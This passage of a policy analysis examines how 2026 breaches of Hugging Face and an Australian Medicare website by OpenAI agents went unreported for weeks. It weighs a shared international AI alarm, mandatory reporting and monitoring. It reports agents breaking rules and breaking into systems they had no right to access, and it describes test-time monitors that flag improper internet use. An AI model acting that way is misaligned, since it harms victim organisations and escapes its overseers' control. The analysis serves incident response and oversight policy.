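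**A single international declarer** would have needed one of the other parties to report the incident first. Even then, neither incident would have met a demanding definition of an emergency, such as Truby's, which requires severe cross-border harm that no country could handle alone. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the impact of the Medicare breach "relatively minor". The declarer could usefully have asked every developer to search its records, but it could have done that without a declaration. Anthropic, a rival developer, reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts after the Hugging Face attack and found no similar breaches of Australian government sites, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*.

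### Knowledge, willingness and the right to trigger

The Medicare dates make it possible to divide the delay by cause.

| Period | Days | Reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Nobody knew about the breach |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI knew and was still investigating |
| 10 to 15 September | 5 | Services Australia had not read the email, then had to check it |
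| 15 to 19 September | 4 | Officials had not yet told the prime minister's office or the AI Safety Institute |

Ignorance accounts for 59% of the 92-day delay, and OpenAI's decision to wait accounts for another 32%. No one was held up by lacking the right to raise an alarm. OpenAI could have written to the Australian government on 12 August without anyone's permission, and Services Australia could have called the intelligence agency as soon as it read the email. Giving more governments or institutes the right to trigger a response would not have shortened the first 83 days, because none of them knew about the incident.

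The Hugging Face attack fits the same pattern, with one possible exception. OpenAI and Hugging Face were free to contact each other throughout, and did so on 17 July, but neither understood what was happening. The exception is the OpenAI team that saw agents breaking the rules in May. Employees usually can't report on their employer's internal systems to outsiders without permission, so a protected route to an AI institute would have given that team a right it probably lacked, though nobody has shown that the team wanted to use one.

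Two incidents at one company are a small and biased sample. Both came to light because somebody eventually looked, and undiscovered breaches don't appear in any timeline. So not knowing about a breach probably accounts for a larger share of the delay than these dates suggest.

### Why earthquakes are easier

The earthquakes that struck Türkiye and Syria in February 2023 were immediately apparent. In such a case, the right to request help is very useful because many people know enough to use it.

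In the 2026 incidents, the best evidence was in the records of OpenAI, whose agents had caused them. Hugging Face detected its break-in but didn't know who was behind it, and Services Australia didn't detect its own. Both depended on OpenAI to search its files, which no outside agency could have done for itself. OpenAI said in October that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data, and that it had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents (Information Age).

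A disease outbreak is a closer comparison, since the 2026 Ebola epidemic also spread unnoticed before officials announced it. But doctors in several towns can each recognise an unusual disease and laboratories can test samples independently, whereas in an AI incident every government may depend on one company's logs.

Better monitoring can reveal some incidents. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors its models during tests, with an alarm that goes off if they use the internet in ways they shouldn't. He said this let the company warn the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours. This is the company's own account, but it is the best available evidence that the 54 days of ignorance were avoidable.

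### Objections to a shared AI alarm

Developers have good reasons not to report incidents, since a notice can bring lawsuits, hostile headlines and questions from regulators, and they may be the only ones who know. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that in September OpenAI publicly discussed a separate case, which it called the "wiki incident", only after Reuters had covered it. OpenAI also said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that existing American transparency laws wouldn't cover these events.

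The obvious response is a legal duty to report incidents by a short deadline, and OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it would support one. On 10 November, Australia's government accepted a review's 18 recommendations and said it would require companies to report such incidents immediately (CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*). But the recommendations contain no reporting rule or start date (EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026).

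A duty to report could also discourage companies from looking for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it chose to search its old records, and a company that never searches will have nothing to report. The duty would therefore need to cover monitoring too, with lighter penalties for companies that report promptly. According to The Decoder, METR goes further and wants independent investigators to have deep access after serious incidents, with a narrower first inquiry to establish the basic facts quickly.

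Secrecy between rival states is harder to deal with. Australian officials classified the breach and planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about it without mutual agreement, even though the company is from a friendly country. Washington and Beijing would be far more guarded with each other, since an alert could reveal a weakness in their defences or how they had detected an intrusion.

But an alert can be useful without revealing much. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations in a day by comparing a few credentials and account details, without handing over their files. Two governments could exchange similar clues privately through the incident channel they are setting up. This wouldn't help if the source was a secret military project, because the government running it would stay silent. The victim could still raise an alert if it had noticed the attack.

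Governments and companies could also misuse a trigger against competitors. A government might report a foreign company's model just before its release, or a company might accuse a rival. Neither incident of 2026 is an example, since the reports came from a victim and from the developer itself. The best protection is for activation to start only a private technical inquiry, so that a false accusation doesn't stop a product launch. The accuser should also have to identify itself and name the affected system and the dates. Otherwise an accusation made with little effort could force a developer into a search as extensive as OpenAI's. A leak could still hurt the accused company.

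Speed is probably the most serious objection. The attack on Hugging Face was over in three days, and Australia's Department of Home Affairs has warned that advanced AI is shortening attacks from days to hours (iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*). An international meeting convened 48 hours after an alert would be too late to stop such an attack, and only automatic controls or the developer's own staff could act in time.

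Other countries could help with the slower work. After OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July, it took until 25 July to stop all training and use of the main model involved, and it was still finding victims in August. In those weeks, governments could have warned other possible targets, shut down vulnerable sites and pressed other developers to search their records. There was also time before the attack, since OpenAI staff saw the first signs more than six weeks earlier. A fast computer worm might not leave that much time, and any arrangement that waits for a person to make a request would be too slow to contain one.
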